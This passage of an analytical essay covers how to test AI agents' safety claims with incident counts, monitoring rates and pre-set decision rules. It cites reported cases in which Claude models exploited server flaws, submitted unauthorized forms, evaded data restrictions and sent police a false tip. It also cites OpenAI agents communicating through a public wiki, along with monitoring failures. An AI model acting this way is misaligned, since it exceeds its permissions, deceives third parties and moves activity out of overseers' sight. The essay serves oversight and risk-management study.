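*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, covers less severe behaviour. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary describes four types of this behaviour, including exploiting software flaws to run commands, submitting forms Claude shouldn't have, and getting around restrictions on public data. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal, a university's analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations there.

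These examples show types of behaviour by Claude, but they don't include a total or the number of runs in which each could have occurred. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times to find rare behaviour. If one such task led to ten unwanted forms, they might all have the same cause, so even a total would be hard to interpret. The examples therefore can't be used to test a claim about how often Claude does these things.

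The report gives a good example of delay. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 8 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it or complained. An assessor who closed the July count at the end of August would have missed the incident and had no reason to expect a correction.

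### A risk that is "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, is low. It supports this with eight narrower claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report is a safety case, but it doesn't give a unit of exposure or a threshold for "low", so no number of incidents could formally reject the claim.

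*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It does not count incidents or calculate a rate. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

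Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A longer clean record under the same monitoring wouldn't remove this doubt, because it concerns the probability of detection. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, a good record with today's models is also poor evidence about more capable ones.

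In one case in the Risk Report, monitoring failed completely. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, a setting meant for Anthropic's staff switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. It also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem. The filters and logging stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting 133 million conversations.

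The monitoring system recorded no misuse on these platforms during those eleven months, but this was no evidence about whether misuse occurred. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, and reviewers who read 62 of these closely found no clear malicious use. If the 62 were a random sample of the flagged conversations, up to about 57 of the 1,197 could be malicious, or 0.43 per million conversations. If the reviewers chose the most suspicious ones, the true number is probably lower. Both estimates leave out malicious conversations that the scan didn't flag.

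### Rates from monitoring

Anthropic has also published figures based on more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21 per million. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

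A blocked decision may have been a false alarm or a minor breach, so 21 per million isn't a rate of serious failures. The high-priority cases, of which there would have been about 220 in August, allow a rough upper estimate. If all of them were seriously harmful and came from the same billion decisions, the rate would be 0.22 per million. A claim of at most one per million would then hold if the monitoring caught at least 22% of seriously harmful actions.

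If an agent made 100 decisions in a typical session, the same 220 cases would amount to 22 per million sessions, and our developer's claim would be false. To check the claim, readers would need the number of sessions and the number of cases that reviewers confirmed as serious.

Percentages without counts are even less useful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises monitoring results for Claude Mythos Preview, including unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (individual model outputs). That is two per million, close to our developer's claimed rate. The figure could be an upper confidence bound based on about 1.5 million completions with no transfers. It could also be a rounded-up observed rate, such as one transfer in 600,000 completions, which would have an upper bound of 7.9 per million.

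Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 18,000 posts on a wiki by autonomous agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate during a web research task. These posts could count as 18,000 incidents or as one. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of similar tasks that OpenAI's agents had carried out, which is missing from the record.

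### What the two industries publish

| Record | Count of incidents | Exposure | Can it test a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | crashes, by severity and place | driverless miles, by place | yes, for serious crashes, but not yet for deaths |
| Cruise and Zoox, in the IIHS study | crashes | none | no |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | four incidents in seven runs | 141,000 runs or 481 million transcripts | only for similar tests |
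| Anthropic, October report | types and examples | none in press accounts | no |
| Anthropic, internal agents | blocked decisions and flagged cases | over a billion decisions | for monitor alarms, but not for confirmed failures |
| OpenAI, wiki incident | about 18,000 posts | none | no |

The Cruise and Zoox row shows that the available data differ among robotaxi companies, as well as between cars and language models. Federal reporting rules gave outsiders crash reports from every robotaxi company, but they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteered its mileage. They could also compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers, because American authorities have counted human crashes and miles for decades. Office agents have no equivalent benchmark unless somebody measures how often human assistants delete records or make payments without permission.

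Detection is also easier for cars, because a serious crash usually brings the police, who have no stake in Waymo's safety record.

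## What should be decided before the first incident?

An AI developer usually classifies its own incidents, picks the test and decides how to respond to the result. If it makes these choices after an incident, it already knows which ones would suit it.

Suppose our agent has two serious incidents in its first 300,000 sessions. A single check at the 5% level rejects the developer's claim, because an agent failing at the claimed rate would have two or more incidents by then only 3.7% of the time. A developer who dislikes this result can switch to the 1% level, or wait for another 100,000 sessions without a serious incident, which would raise that probability to 6.2%. A critic can likewise choose the level and timing that favor rejection. Each choice is defensible by itself, so bad faith is hard to prove.

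Ordinary risk management avoids this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which organisations decide during planning how much risk is acceptable, before they identify or analyse any particular risk.

### A written rule for the agent

A rule for our agent might look like this.

| What to fix | Choice |
|---|---|
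| Incident | An unauthorised action that causes injury or a loss above $10,000, including staff time. Two reviewers outside the product team classify each case without knowing the current count. |
| Clusters | Incidents from one attack count once towards rejection. The developer publishes both totals. |
| Exposure | Live sessions of version 3 with access to customers' data. The check for support leaves out the last 30 days of sessions, because reports about them may still arrive. |
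| Tests | For support, the upper confidence bound. For rejection, the bet on rates of two, four and ten per million, which rejects the claim at 20 units. |
| Error rates | 5% for each test. |
| Who decides | The head of safety acts at the lower threshold, and a committee with no sales targets at the higher one. Only the board can overrule the committee, and it has to publish its reasons. |

The agent reaches the lower threshold when an incident leaves the upper bound above one per million, so the record doesn't support the claim. The developer then investigates, stops adding customers, and has a person approve every deletion and payment for four weeks. The agent reaches the higher threshold when the bet rejects the claim. The developer then withdraws the claim and either suspends the agent or rolls it back to an earlier version without the fault.

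| Incidents so far | Lower threshold, if they occur within | Higher threshold, if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 million sessions | never |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 91,000 sessions |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 376,000 |
| 4 | 9.15 million | 691,000 |

These figures assume that the developer hears of nearly every incident.

Even a good agent will often reach the lower threshold. One with half the claimed failure rate has a 91% chance of an incident in its first 4.74 million sessions, and one with a tenth of the claimed rate has a 38% chance. The developer must therefore be able to tolerate the first response even when it turns out to be unnecessary. An agent that meets the claim is much less likely to reach the higher threshold, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so.

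A fixed rule can also be wrong for a case that nobody foresaw. It seems best to let the head of safety at any time do more than the rule requires, but to make it hard for anyone to do less.

### How much doubt justifies acting?

The higher threshold has a low error rate, but it delays the rejection of a false claim. An agent with three times the claimed failure rate will cause about nine serious incidents, on average, before the bet reaches that threshold, and one with ten times the claimed rate will cause about three. Whether to wait that long depends on how the harm from those incidents compares with the harm from wrongly rejecting a true claim.

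Let q be the probability that the claim is false. Let C be the net cost of responding if the claim is true, and L the net loss from failing to respond if it is false. On average, responding wastes (1 − q)C and failing to respond loses qL. Responding is better when qL is larger than (1 − q)C, which means

q > C / (C + L).

Suppose the agent runs 100,000 sessions a week and a serious incident costs $100,000 on average. Requiring human approval for four weeks would cost $80,000 and prevent every serious incident in that time. If the true rate is one incident per million sessions, the approvals prevent an average of 0.4 incidents and save $40,000, which is $40,000 less than they cost, so C is $40,000. If the rate is ten per million, they prevent an average of four incidents and save $400,000, which is $320,000 more than they cost, so L is $320,000. The developer should require approvals when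 the probability of the higher rate is above 40/360, or about 11%.

For the assessor in the earlier example, who began with 5% doubt, one incident in 100,000 sessions raises that doubt to 18%, which is enough to justify the approvals. A single incident can never raise it to the higher threshold. By the same calculation, one incident justifies the approvals if it occurs within about 160,000 sessions, and two incidents justify them if both occur within about 416,000.

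More severe harms lower the threshold quickly. If an average incident costs $180,000, C falls to $8,000, L rises to $640,000, and the developer should act when the probability is above 1.2%. The assessor's initial 5% doubt already exceeds that, so the agent should start with human approvals, which the developer can drop after about 160,000 clean sessions. If an incident costs more than $200,000, the approvals are worth their cost even if the agent fails at exactly the claimed rate.

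The calculation can also show that limits would do more harm than good. After one incident in three million sessions, a rate of ten per million is practically impossible. The developer should still investigate, but the head of safety can lift the limits as soon as the cause is clear.

These results depend on how bad the agent could be if the claim is false. As in the earlier airliner example, a small chance that a claim is badly wrong can account for most of the average risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend preparing backup claims.

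Suppose our assessor is 95% sure that the failure rate is one per million sessions but, if that claim is wrong, can rule out only rates above one in a thousand. The average risk could then be as high as 51 per million. Now suppose the permission checks justify 99% confidence in a backup claim of ten per million, even if the main claim is false. The worst-case average then falls to about two per million. A developer who wants to use ten per million as the alternative in its cost calculation needs evidence of this kind.

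### What the cause of an incident can show

A failure can also disprove an assumption in the safety case, even if it doesn't count as an incident. Suppose the safety case assumes that the permission check stops every deletion the customer hasn't approved. One unapproved deletion gets past the check, and the customer restores the files for $500. This isn't an incident under the rule, so the count stays at zero, but the assumption is false. If the assessor's confidence in the agent's engineering goal then falls from 90% to 50%, the number of clean sessions needed under conservative Bayesian inference rises from 755,000 to three million.

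A developer can prepare for such discoveries by attaching a measurement to each important assumption. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety performance indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and engineers have to look for the root cause. Staying within the threshold doesn't prove the claim, since an indicator can miss violations.

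The standard doesn't let companies rely only on "lagging" indicators, such as crashes. They also need "leading" indicators that give warning before anyone gets hurt, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. For our agent, a lagging indicator could be the betting total, with a threshold of 20 units. One leading indicator could be the number of unapproved deletions that get past the permission check, with a threshold of one. Another could be the share of risky sessions, since the claim in the earlier example became false once that share passed about 1.8%.

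Responses to a violation range from reducing a vehicle's speed to restricting where it can drive or grounding the whole fleet. The time allowed for a response depends on the fleet's size and how much the risk has risen. An agent with ten million sessions a day would need some automatic responses, because it could cause many incidents before a committee met.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose judging the set of leading indicators inadequate if a serious loss occurs and none of them gave warning. This check seems a valuable addition to any incident review. However, their paper only argues how indicators should help and offers no data on how often they have prevented losses. They acknowledge that a warning may come too late for anyone to respond.

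### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The first incident of a new kind suggests that there may be other kinds not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a way to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of incidents so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

Suppose our agent has three incidents in three million sessions, each of a different kind. The estimated chance that the next session produces a new kind of incident is one in a million, the same as the overall observed failure rate. Repairing all three faults would therefore give little reason to expect fewer incidents. If all three incidents were of the same kind, the estimate would be zero and a repair would look much more promising, though three incidents are too few to rely on.

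*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that developers can check after every session. The method uses imaginary bets that the chance of a new failure type is below a given level. These bets lose money when a new type appears and gain money when none does. Early testing usually finds many new types, which would wipe out any money bet from the start, so the method divides the money among bets that start at different times. The bound holds because the chance of a new type can only fall as testers see more types, provided the system and its tasks stay the same.

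The researchers tested the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 types of failure. The chance that a session would show a new type started at about 15%, and the method took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. In another version, an imperfect judge labels most sessions and only some get a reliable check. This reduced the number of reliable labels to 896 but took 8,943 sessions.

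A 10% chance per session is 100,000 times our developer's claimed rate. To show that new kinds of serious harm occur at most once in a million sessions, the developer would need at least three million sessions without any. The method is therefore more useful for minor unauthorised actions, which are common enough to study before release. It also doesn't account for the severity of a failure, and Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on expected harm if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited damage.

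Their definition of "unseen" is useful even without the statistics. A developer can treat a failure as new if none of its existing fixes would have prevented it. The written rule could then require wider limits after a new kind of failure than after a repeat of a known one.

### Letting safe use earn more exposure

A developer can reduce the harm from unknown failures by limiting a new system's use at first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast that use can grow. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future use for which the chance of an accident stays below a chosen limit, given the accident-free use so far. In their model, the horizon is a fixed multiple of past use, and the multiple depends on the initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults.

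| Initial confidence | Future use with at most a 5% chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past use |
| 82% | 1 times |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 95% | 100 times |

Nobody can be 90% sure that our agent has no faults, but an assessor who is 90% sure that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million can use the same multiple, because over short periods that rate is almost as good as zero. After 10,000 clean sessions, the developer could allow three times as many, or 30,000 more. If those were also clean, the next stages would be 120,000 and then 480,000 sessions, each three times the total so far. Each of these later stages would have at most about a 5% chance of an incident. The first 10,000 sessions have a higher chance, up to 10%, but they expose the fewest customers.

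The horizon is an amount of use, so faster growth shortens it in calendar time. If a fleet of cars grows steadily, its total mileage grows with the square of time, so doubling the time quadruples the mileage. A multiple of three lets the total quadruple, so a year of safe driving supports one more year. One of Bishop and colleagues' examples uses a multiple of five. A pilot fleet of five vehicles runs safely for two years, and then ten vehicles are added each month. The horizon drops to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

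Software use can grow far more abruptly. If our agent has completed 160,000 clean sessions at 10,000 a week, its horizon of 480,000 sessions would last 48 weeks at the same pace. If the developer opened the agent to everyone and use jumped to a million sessions a day, the horizon would last less than 12 hours.

In this model, confidence in future safety falls to zero after a single accident. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, because a system that meets a strict goal should almost never have an early accident. If our agent failed at exactly the goal rate, it would have a 0.6% chance of an incident in its first 640,000 sessions. The rule should therefore stop any expansion after an incident during these stages. Once a system has run so long that even a safe one would have accidents, the model no longer applies and the rule has to use the count-based thresholds instead.

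### What AI developers have written down

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The triggers for action in these frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and lists commitments to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the necessary protections are ready. Such a trigger can work before anyone gets hurt, which is important for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't specify what a developer should do when a deployed agent starts deleting customers' records. Only some frameworks include incident reporting channels, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025).

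*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No developer set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on looking for new kinds of risk after release. The scores involve judgement and cover only written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

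Commitments to halt development when protections fall short were also weak. The best score was 50%, shared by four developers. One of them, xAI, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Most frameworks had fairly clear procedures for deciding whether to release a model, but only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had a formal management committee for risk. OpenAI had a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders could make decisions without it.

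At the time, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let the companies judge their protections relative to what rivals were doing. One argument for this is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm if others release equally dangerous models. But it means outsiders can't tell in advance what a company will do.

The closest thing to a written trigger for field data was in an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. For models that needed stronger protections, it required the company to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk range. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially updated version in February 2026. Earlier versions had also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy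 Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is organised around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The August risk report sets no threshold for "low" risk, so it doesn't provide a replacement trigger.

Other developers have published parts of a rule. OpenAI says its incident plans include escalation thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for updating safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to test its safeguards regularly. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommends measurable thresholds to Meta and others, and calls for an end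 to "backsliding on pause commitments".

Lee and colleagues found that published safety cases rarely reflect that developers keep discovering new capabilities and failures through testing. They propose templates that link claims to live measurements, much as UL 4600 does for cars.

The law may discourage developers from making more precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise to suspend an agent after three incidents in 376,000 sessions is much easier to break than a promise to respond "as appropriate." Regulators could remove the advantage of vague promises by requiring every framework to include numerical triggers.
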